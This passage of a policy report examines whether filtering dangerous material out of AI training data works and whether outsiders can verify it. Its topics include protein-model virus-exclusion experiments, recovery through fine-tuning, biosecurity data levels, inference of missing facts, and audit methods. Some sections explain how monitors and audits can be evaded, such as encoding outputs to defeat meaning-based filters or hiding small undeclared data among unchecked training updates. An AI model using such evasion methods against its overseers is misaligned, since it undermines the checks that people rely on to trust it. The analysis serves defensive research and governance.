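In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published the most thorough test so far. They trained 23 protein models from scratch with the design of ESM-2, a widely used predecessor of ESM3. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in which viral proteins their training data left out.

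The four exclusions were nested. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the 49.5 million sequences. The second removed all virus families that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, for a total of 4.8%. At 3 billion parameters, the group trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest exclusions.

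The group then tested each model on three tasks. The first was the training task, predicting hidden amino acids, on proteins that were not in the model's training data. The second was ranking mutations by their effect, which the group checked against 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. For the third, the group used the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein touch once it folds.

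The table shows how removing all viruses from the training data affected performance on viral proteins. The prediction error is in nats, a logarithmic unit. A rise of 0.173 nats means the model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average.

| Parameters | Rise in prediction error (nats) | Change in rank correlation on mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
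| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

On mutations, only the declines in the two largest models are statistically significant. Contact prediction followed a similar pattern, with the largest model losing 2.8 percentage points of precision on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, prediction error stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact prediction improved slightly in some models. This is a cleaner separation than anyone has shown for text, where filtering tends to reduce performance on the harmless material closest to the hazard.

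Excluding virus data had a larger effect on larger models because the filtered models improved more slowly with size, as in Rathi and Radford's language models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the filtered one.

A narrow exclusion achieved much of the effect. At 650 million parameters, removing only the families that infect humans raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, while the broadest exclusion, which removed 42 times as many sequences, raised it by 0.161. The non-viral lookalikes, which a developer relying on labels would have left in the training data, mattered more in the largest model. Removing them as well as the viruses raised the error by another 0.086 nats, making the total increase half as large again as the increase from removing the viruses alone.

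### One family accounts for most of the loss

The effect varied widely between virus families. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, *Retroviridae*, which includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in prediction error in the largest model. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation ranking had got worse. The correlation for this family fell by an average of 0.342 across six sets of measurements. Those six sets account for just over half of the total fall across all 31, and without them the average fall would be about 0.07 instead of 0.124.

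For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, apparently because the unfiltered model was not very good at predicting most viruses to begin with. Excluding virus data tended to lower performance more for families that the unfiltered model predicted better. The largest drop was for retroviruses, which it had predicted best.

The average of 0.124 is therefore a poor guide to any particular virus. On influenza, for example, the filtered and unfiltered models were about equally weak. ESM-2 is known to do worse on viral proteins than some other protein models, so withholding the same data might weaken a stronger model more.

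There are other reasons for caution. The group tested only one model design. They trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the variation between sizes. They stopped training at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of excluding virus data was still growing at that point, which suggests that their figures understate it. Most importantly, none of the three tasks measures the ability to cause harm. Nobody has worked out how much a given fall in correlation lowers the risk of someone making a dangerous virus, and Maiwald and colleagues do not attempt to.

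### The cost of restoring what was left out

Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins brought the filtered models back to the average level of the unfiltered ones on both prediction error and mutation ranking. The most expensive case, prediction error at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, this fine-tuning took at most about 0.4% of the computing used in pretraining. The models did not fully recover on every individual set of measurements, and fine-tuning slightly worsened their performance on non-viral proteins.

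The cost of recovery rose with model size, from a negligible amount for the smallest models to roughly $15 of computing at 650 million parameters. Larger models also needed more data to recover, as a share of their pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but it would have to rise far above $79 to deter anyone with a serious purpose.

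The estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, which was a large part of the protection in *Deep Ignorance*. For proteins it is a much smaller part, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, with labels that make viruses easy to exclude and also easy to put back.

Fine-tuning still takes some skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that when the data are public and the weights are open, excluding virus data slows or deters an adversary but doesn't block one. As its title suggests, AI systems that write and run code may reduce that delay.

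Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered model regained some of its lost ability after further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. The training closed 63% of the model's original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests chosen to be unlike the training material. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. But a developer who certified the filtered model at release would have described a level of ability that ordinary, harmless research could raise.

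### Controlling the data at its source

If anyone can put the missing data back, a lasting safeguard has to limit access to either the model or the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes limiting access to the data. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much each type could contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model, with stricter access at higher levels.

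| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approved uses, in a secure research environment |
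| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and only results that have passed a check can leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, though not for large AI training runs. Under the proposal, a model trained on the most hazardous data in such an environment could not leave in raw form either.

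Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the classification rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. They would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because public health then depends on sharing data quickly. The rules would cover only newly created data, so sequences that are already public would stay public.

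Much of the research the restrictions would affect is useful. *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* (2025) argues that current protein models are often biased against viral proteins because those proteins are underrepresented. It treats further training on them as a remedy. Doctors also use viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, as Oliver Crook, who worked on both the protein-model study and the data proposal, pointed out to The New York Times (2026).

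The scheme depends on two assumptions that Bloomfield and colleagues call unproven. One is that a model needs data on a given kind of virus to perform well on that kind. The other is that training on measurements of what viruses do, which make up the upper levels, is more dangerous than training on sequences alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and write that they would have to revise the levels if models prove to generalise well from limited types of data.

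The protein experiment offers some support for the first assumption. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of their 650-million-parameter model, performance fell mainly on those families. The many other viruses still in the data did not make up for the missing ones. Controls on a few families could therefore limit what models know about those families, but they would have little effect on others, so the board would have to predict which families will matter.

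Wei and colleagues found more generalization in Evo 2, where training on some viruses improved the model's predictions for related ones. The two results may be compatible, since a model could generalize between close relatives but not from one viral family to another. They also come from different kinds of model, and nobody has run the same test on both.

The evidence is less favourable to the second assumption. Bare sequences, which belong in level 1, were enough to restore the filtered models' ability to rank the effects of viral mutations. The upper levels are largely meant to restrict abilities of that kind. Even with full data, the models were only moderately good at the task, so a really dangerous model may still need detailed measurements. These are expensive and take expertise to produce, so Bloomfield and colleagues think that controlling them could achieve a lot. It is too late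 to control the sequences already in public databases.

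## Can a model produce what it was never taught?

Filtering text and withholding sequences control what a model learns in training, but a model that never trained on a document may still be able to produce its contents. It could look them up, get them from a user who pastes them into the conversation, or work them out from related material that the developer left in the training data.

### Material that enters the conversation

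O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use hazardous text in their prompts. They had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts, taken from biology papers in the collection that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstracts, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

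Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still read them in text it is given. The test only required a model to find one answer in one paragraph, so it doesn't show that such a small model could combine several papers into a plan.

Larger models can do more with what they find, though some do much better than others. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents research calculations in theoretical physics and let them search the web. One problem concerned four dimensions, but the relevant paper covered a five-dimensional case. Two of the weaker agents used the paper's formulas unchanged. The two strongest solved the problem, which had taken one of the paper's authors about a day.

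Jerry Wei expected filtering to matter less as models do more of this kind of research themselves. He added that Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of data, but filtering did not give enough assurance against misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the material, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is a good argument when someone only needs to locate a document, but it is weaker when they have the document and can't follow it, because a model that explains and adapts a technical paper gives help that a search engine does not.

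### Does monitoring make exclusion redundant?

Wei's argument extends even to a perfect filter, one that removes all of a model's hazardous knowledge, does no other damage and withstands fine-tuning. The model could still find the material with a search tool and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer must train the model not to do so or monitor its conversations. But those safeguards should also stop a model from using hazardous knowledge it learned in training, so on this view the filter adds nothing.

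The argument assumes that the other safeguards work and that the developer can run them, but the developer can't run them once a model's weights are public or stolen. The effect of filtering the training data stays with the model wherever it runs, at least until someone retrains it.

Filtering can also help when the developer hosts the model, because safeguards sometimes fail. Someone who gets past an unfiltered model's refusals only has to ask a question, but with a filtered model they must also supply the missing material or have the model search for it, which gives a monitor more to detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is logged in.

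However, if nobody can monitor a downloaded open-weight model, its user can also connect it to a search engine without being stopped. For these models, filtering protects only to the extent that the missing material is hard to find or the model is bad at using it.

### Why no filter on meaning can be complete

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that no monitoring filter that judges text by its meaning can catch everything. They contrast this with judging text by its form, such as looking for a banned word, which is easy to do reliably but misses harmful text that avoids the word.

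Part of their case concerns computer programs, which models can both read and write. Whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines, but they cite the difficulty of detecting malware as a sign that the problem remains hard in practice.

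Their other proof holds even for text of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, that the user can decode it, and that the filter has no information about which code the user chose. A forbidden answer is still forbidden in code, since the user can recover it. But for any harmless-looking message, some code turns a forbidden answer into exactly that message. Any message could therefore be a forbidden answer, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

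The proof describes a worst case and covers only filters that examine the output. Glukhov and colleagues noted that it would not apply to a system that also examined the user's request. They also doubted that every model of the time could follow arbitrary codes, though they thought models with tools for running programs could.

The proofs are a bigger problem for monitoring than for data filtering, because training documents already exist, in a finite number, and few were written to hide their meaning from a filter. But Glukhov and colleagues also observe that permitted pieces can add up to a forbidden whole, and this does apply to filtering. A filter that judges documents one at a time can't assess what they imply together. In the cases Glukhov and colleagues discuss, a person has to know how to combine the pieces, but a model might combine them itself during training.

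### Inferring what the training data left out

In the 1970s, a student and a magazine writer each made this kind of inference, piecing together an account of nuclear weapon design largely from public sources. Language models have a related ability that researchers call out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses what it learned in training to reach a conclusion when the evidence isn't in its prompt.

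Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with geography in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between known cities and five cities identified only by number. One of the five was Paris, but no statement said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the numbered city it was paired with. When asked which cities the numbers stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average.

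The model had apparently made the inference during training. A model without this fine-tuning essentially failed to make it when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step. The fine-tuned model's parameters therefore held a fact that no training document had stated. A developer who removes a hazardous fact from the training data but leaves the evidence for it could likewise produce a model that contains the fact.

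The method was unreliable on harder tasks. When trained on the mixed outputs of two arithmetic functions, the model did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached a similarly cautious conclusion.

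*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several later studies that found models inferring general traits from narrow training. One model, fine-tuned on insecure code, described its own code as insecure. Another, fine-tuned on bird names from the 19th century, began to act as if it lived then. These results show that training data can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the data's subject, but they don't show that a model can reconstruct a missing technical fact.

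A missing concept may be harder to infer than a missing fact. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained small models on arithmetic with the digits one to nine and then gave them problems involving zero. The models failed, even those that were first trained on ordinary English. They had no such trouble when the researchers held out a different digit. Tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved their performance substantially. The largest model had only 124 million parameters, so current systems might do better without any examples.

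Models trained only on old text provide another test, because their training data should not include later discoveries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. It solved some of the problems, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Larger models did better, but improvement was slow.

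The same model also knew some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering. A modern document can be misdated, for example, and a later edition of an old book can have a new introduction. A filter for hazardous chemistry will probably miss things too, because hazardous chemistry is harder to recognise than text from after a certain date.

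Leaks also make inference hard to study. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that asks a model about 2,344 historical events and treats correct answers about events after its training cutoff as evidence of leakage. This works because nobody could deduce most historical events in advance. In chemistry, however, a correct answer about a removed fact could come from a leaked document or from sound reasoning, and the answer alone would not show which.

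How well exclusion works may therefore depend on the kind of fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) draws on an earlier distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model can learn an arbitrary fact, such as the year a novel came out, only from a source, while a systematic fact, such as which of two decimals is larger, follows from rules. Filtering should work better on arbitrary facts. Protein models transfer weakly between viral families, which suggests that biology contains many such facts. Chemistry and physics have more general rules to reason from, but they also depend on measured values that no model can deduce.

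### Evidence from current scientific work

Uzunoglu and colleagues place scientific discoveries between the two kinds of fact, because existing knowledge makes some guesses plausible without settling whether they are true. They trained open-weight models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The models recovered some results from after their knowledge cutoffs, and recovered more when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

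Their theory also implies that correct guesses come mixed with false ones. If γ is the average probability that a plausible candidate proposed by the model is true, then among those candidates

expected true proposals ÷ expected false proposals = γ ÷ (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5, the model produces one false proposal for every true one. At γ = 0.1, it produces nine false proposals for every true one, and someone has to find out which are true. A computer can often check a proposal in mathematics, but checking one in chemistry or biology usually takes an experiment.

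The strongest current models are very good at calculations with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without search. The two open-weight models in the test solved 27 and 21 with search, and 25 and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so the small differences between scores with and without search may be due to chance.

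The models may have relied on memory rather than inference in the offline tests. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialised papers, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature. They also could not rule out that answers had leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The results show that cutting off a model's internet access does little if it has already learned the material, but not how a model would do if its developer had removed that literature from its training data.

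Problems set in altered versions of known theories come closer to testing inference, because a model can't simply recall a published result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five models 43 such problems without letting them look anything up. The weakest model solved 8 and the strongest solved 32. Older and lower physics scores deserve some suspicion. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade models' answers and found that leading benchmarks contained faulty evaluations and were close to saturation.

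According to The Decoder, the researcher Zahavy argues that language models cannot come up with a cause that no one has yet described in words. He accepts that they can find patterns and increasingly carry out deductions. Even if he is right, this limit gives little reassurance about existing weapons, which rest on established science and would not require a new theory.

Physics calculations are still a poor guide to practical weapons work. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* are well defined and extend known results by known methods. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that current agents are not good at choosing problems or changing direction when one proves too hard. Building a weapon also requires materials, equipment, hands-on skill and the ability to notice when a procedure has gone wrong, none of which these tests measure. But the tests do show that a developer should not assume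 a capable model will fail to fill a gap in its knowledge when the missing step is a calculation.

### Which claims survive

The three routes affect claims of exclusion, absence and inability differently.

| Route | Exclusion | Absence | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model looks the material up | Survives | Survives | Fails if the model can find and use it |
| A user supplies the material | Survives | Survives | Fails if explaining or applying it counts as help |
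| The model infers the material | Survives | May fail | May fail |

The claim of exclusion remains true in all three cases because it concerns only what the developer trained the model on. The claim of absence remains true in the first two because reading a document in a conversation does not change the model's parameters. Inference can make it false if the model draws the conclusion during training, as in the experiment with Paris. If the model instead works out the answer while responding, its parameters may hold only the premises. The claim would then be true, but of little use to anyone worried about what the model can do.

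The claim that a model cannot produce dangerous knowledge is the hardest to maintain. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that the model adds nothing to what a person could do with the same documents and a search engine. Even to support that, testers would have to give the model those documents, a search tool and time to reason, and compare the results with those of people working without the model.

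## Can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

The claim that dangerous material was excluded from training is the most robust of the three, but outsiders did not see the training, which took place inside a company's data centre. They can read what the developer discloses, test the finished model or, if the developer cooperates, check a record of the training.

### What developers disclose

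O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that some model providers reported filtering their training data for safety, but that none described how they filtered it, how much they removed or what effect they measured on the model. They thought companies withheld these details to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits.

They had in mind documents like OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025). An outsider can learn from it that OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and what the filter was for, but cannot judge how well it worked.

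Newer descriptions are just as general. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce potential risks. OpenAI's public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra (2026), written for the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes the pretraining data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "large, diverse datasets". OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in the composition of its pretraining data, which gives outsiders another reason to want details.

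A few developers have disclosed more. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their filtering methods and the measured effect, but for an experimental model, not one that Anthropic sells. Moonshot AI reported a measured effect for hacking. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open reported what they removed, how many sequences they removed, and how the model compared with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Developers of language models could publish the same three things.

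Developers who publish a model's weights often disclose little about its training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 models and model groups released up to August 2026 against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than ten. Most gave the size of the dataset, but only five adequately described how the developer acquired the data, and none adequately broke it down by subject. The other 14 entries, whose developers also release training code and data or enough information to reproduce them, met 16.07 criteria on average.

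Disclosure is not improving steadily either. Islam and Zaman compared disclosure scores for successive releases within model families and found that they fell in 11 of 24 cases and rose in six. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's data and the proportion drawn from each, but its reports on later Llama models contain no equivalent list. A low score means that a developer's documents fell short of a criterion, but the developer may still have filtered its data carefully.

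### What each check can establish

The table lists the possible checks roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can establish | What the outsider needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements and logs | Who made the claim, and that nobody has altered the record since | The signed record | The developer can sign a false or partial record |
| Sampling the training data | Roughly how much hazardous text the data contain | The data | Rare documents escape, and the developer may have trained on other data |
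| Membership inference | Whether the model probably trained on particular texts | The texts and the model's word probabilities | The signal is weak in large models |
| Re-running parts of training | That the recorded data produced these weights | Data, code, saved weights and suitable hardware | Small additions can escape |
| Secure hardware | Which software and data the chips loaded | Signed logs and trust in the chip maker | Whoever holds the chips may tamper with them |
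| Cryptographic proof | That a stated computation took place | The proof | Very high cost for training |

### Signed records and samples

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. If a developer signs and publishes the hash of its dataset before release, it can't later swap in a cleaner dataset unnoticed. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that links such signed records across a model's life, but leaves coordination between many protected machines to future work, even though large models train on many machines at once.

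A signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement. An auditor has to look at the data to find out whether the statement is true, and a random sample is a poor way to find rare documents. In the earlier example, a filter left 20,000 hazardous documents among about 396 million. An auditor would have to read around 60,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding even one of them. To be 95% confident that no more than 100 remained, the auditor would have to read about 12 million and find no hazardous ones. A program could search the whole dataset instead, but it would be another filter, which could also miss hazardous documents and flag harmless ones.

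The auditor also has to know that the developer trained the model only on this dataset. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who first trains a model on a private collection and then continues training it on the approved data. An auditor who inspected the approved data would find nothing wrong.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's predictions whether it was trained on a particular text. A model usually predicts a text a little better if it was trained on it, so testers look for texts that the model predicts unusually well. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them, so the best tests compare the model with reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

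Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, works under good conditions. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Repetition made detection easier, with the AUC for a small model rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when it trained twice on half as much text.

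An outsider could hardly do even this with a commercial model, because each reference model requires another pretraining run. Tests that skip the reference models need less computing power, but they often do no better than guessing. Some appeared to reach an AUC of about 0.8, but their designers had compared texts from before the model's cutoff date with texts from after it. Hayes and colleagues point out that this undermines the results, since a test can succeed by recognising newer writing.

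*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Anyone who accuses a developer of training on a text must show that the test rarely gives false positives. Measuring that rate requires models trained the same way but without the text, which the accuser doesn't have. The paper allows three exceptions: the data's owner planted a random string in it, the owner watermarked it, or the tester can get the model to reproduce the text. If the owner picked the string at random from 1,000 candidates, a model that wasn't trained on the data would have a one in 1,000 chance of predicting that string best.

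All three exceptions prove that a text was present, but failing to find such a trace doesn't show that the text was absent. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate test for absence. It relies on the tendency of two models that haven't trained on a set of documents to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict. On one set of Wikipedia texts, the correlation between two such models' rankings was 0.84. It fell to 0.25 after one of the models had trained on the texts.

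The tester starts with a reference model known not to have trained on the suspect documents. They make a second version of it by training it on those documents while also teaching it to imitate the model under investigation. They then calculate

Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(exposed reference, target),

where ρ is the correlation between two models' rankings and the target is the model under investigation. If Δ is reliably above zero, the target behaves more like the model that never trained on the documents. The test needs as few as 100 documents, and it gave the right answer on all the datasets that Shetty and colleagues tried.

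This test would be awkward to use for weapons knowledge. The tester would need to obtain the hazardous documents and train a model on them, and would also need a reference model that had not been trained on them. Shetty and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model whose training data predate the documents, but much of the relevant chemistry is older than any language model. Even if the test finds that a model was not trained on a collection as a whole, the model may still have been trained on a few of its documents.

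### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can check the training with the developer's help. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers keep a training transcript, which consists of the data, the training settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but that would take as much computing as the original.

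Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a method that takes less computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define a proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their procedure has three parts.

The developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character in one document would then scramble the order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

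The verifier next looks for traces of memorization. For a document d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = average prediction error on held-out documents − prediction error on d.

M tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then fades. If the developer made up the checkpoints, or skipped much of the data it declared, this pattern is missing or weaker. Finally, the verifier repeats the training between some checkpoints of its choosing and compares the resulting weights with those the developer reported.

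Checking 1% of the documents for memorization adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, not counting the repeated stretches. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million parameters and found the same memorization pattern in models with up to a billion.

The procedure is weakest at detecting small amounts of hidden data, which is the case that matters most for weapons knowledge. A verifier can't test whether a model has memorized a hidden document without knowing what the document contains. Repeating a stretch of training can expose hidden data, but only if the verifier picks the right stretch. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection, even though their method requires the verifier to see the developer's data, code and weights.

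*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical recent version. Its software writes a signed entry for every update of the model, with a fingerprint of the weights before and after and a hash of the data. It then repeats a random sample of the updates to check whether the declared data produce the recorded change. Anyone can later ask whether a particular text was in the declared data. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

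Liu and Sharma repeated 1% of the updates and detected undeclared data almost every time, in amounts large enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model. But they had spread those data evenly over the training run. If a developer uses undeclared data in k updates and the software repeats each update with probability p, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, the chance of detection is 95% for 300 updates but only 5% for five. The main model in the 2023 study processed about 490,000 tokens per update, so five updates could hold the 2.09 million tokens that undid the strongest safeguard in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. A model might forget text it was trained on so briefly, unless that training came near the end. Repeating more updates would raise the chance of detection but take more computing power.

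The system also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter this program. This is an engineering assumption, and a developer with strong reasons to cheat would have plenty of time to try.

Even an accurate replay of the training run can mislead a verifier who doesn't read the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a "training" program that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust. In principle, the verifier could then check almost every property of the run without learning the developer's secrets.

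### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's operator cannot read or change it. When the program starts, the chip signs a measurement of the loaded software, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection extends to the current Nvidia chips that run AI models.

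Checking the training data takes a further step. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which the hardware also certifies a key that signs all data and code loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm what went into the training run, but still has to examine the data for hazardous material because the hardware only identifies the files.

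This protection was designed largely for customers who rent computers. In an audit, the developer is under suspicion and may also own the machines. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Nvidia did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that users must therefore trust the manufacturer and also trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. An auditor would have more confidence in chips held by a third party.

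Running a model this way adds little overhead. The survey cites less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Training is harder on older equipment, where only the central processor is protected. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside such a processor as often impractical, and instead has the processor recompute random samples of the work done on faster, unprotected chips. Small additions can again escape a random check.

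### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation gave a particular result without revealing the data or weights behind it. An outsider can check the proof in seconds or less, without having to trust the developer or a chip maker.

Producing the proof takes the most computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. That is also for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. At the same ratio, proving a whole pretraining run would take around a thousand times the computing of the run.

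Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid that work by proving how the finished model behaves. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. They estimate that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds, however long its training took. An auditor could use this to make sure that the developer doesn't substitute another model during a test. But Liang and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a guarantee of where the model came from.

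Earlier proof systems can show that the training computation was correct, but *ZKPROV* (2025) points out that they assume the developer was allowed to use the data. *ZKPROV* tries to add a proof that the dataset came from an approved source. Somebody would still need to check that source for weapons material.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

One good example, such as a model reciting a planted string or a long passage, can prove that the model was trained on particular material, but to prove that it wasn't, a developer has to account for everything the model learned from.

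The developer's account of training has to start from random weights, or hidden earlier training could go unnoticed, and it has to cover every later stage. Fine-tuning is fairly easy to record. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts, is harder because the training data are generated during the run. Choi and colleagues' procedure requires the developer to fix the data in advance, so they could not apply it to reinforcement learning, which developers now use for much of their training.

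Synthetic data, which is text written by other models, is another gap. OpenAI lists it among the data used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the model that wrote the text had learned hazardous material, it could pass some of it on, and a list of the new model's sources would not show where that material came from. A filter can screen the synthetic text but will make the usual errors. For a full account, the auditor would need the training records of the model that wrote the text and of any model that had written text for that one. Documentation of these links can lapse even among the most open developers. Islam and Zaman found that OLMo 2 met their criterion for reporting dependence on other models but OLMo 3 did not, even though OLMo 3's training data and code are public.

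Developers and auditors also have to agree on what the training data should exclude. The simplest definition is a list of documents, which a program can look up by their hashes. But a hash identifies exact wording, so a translation or paraphrase of a listed document would pass. A definition by subject covers these cases, but someone has to decide what counts as part of the subject. The two sides could agree on a classifier and threshold, and the auditor could run the classifier on every document. That would show only that the data had passed the filter, and the filter's error rate would limit how confidently anyone could conclude that the data contained no hazardous material.

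Publishing the definition can be a problem, because a precise account of what a filter for real weapons knowledge selects could help someone find that knowledge. For nuclear weapons, parts of the definition are also classified. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their filter because they were removing only proxy knowledge.

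## Can testing show that a model is unable to help?

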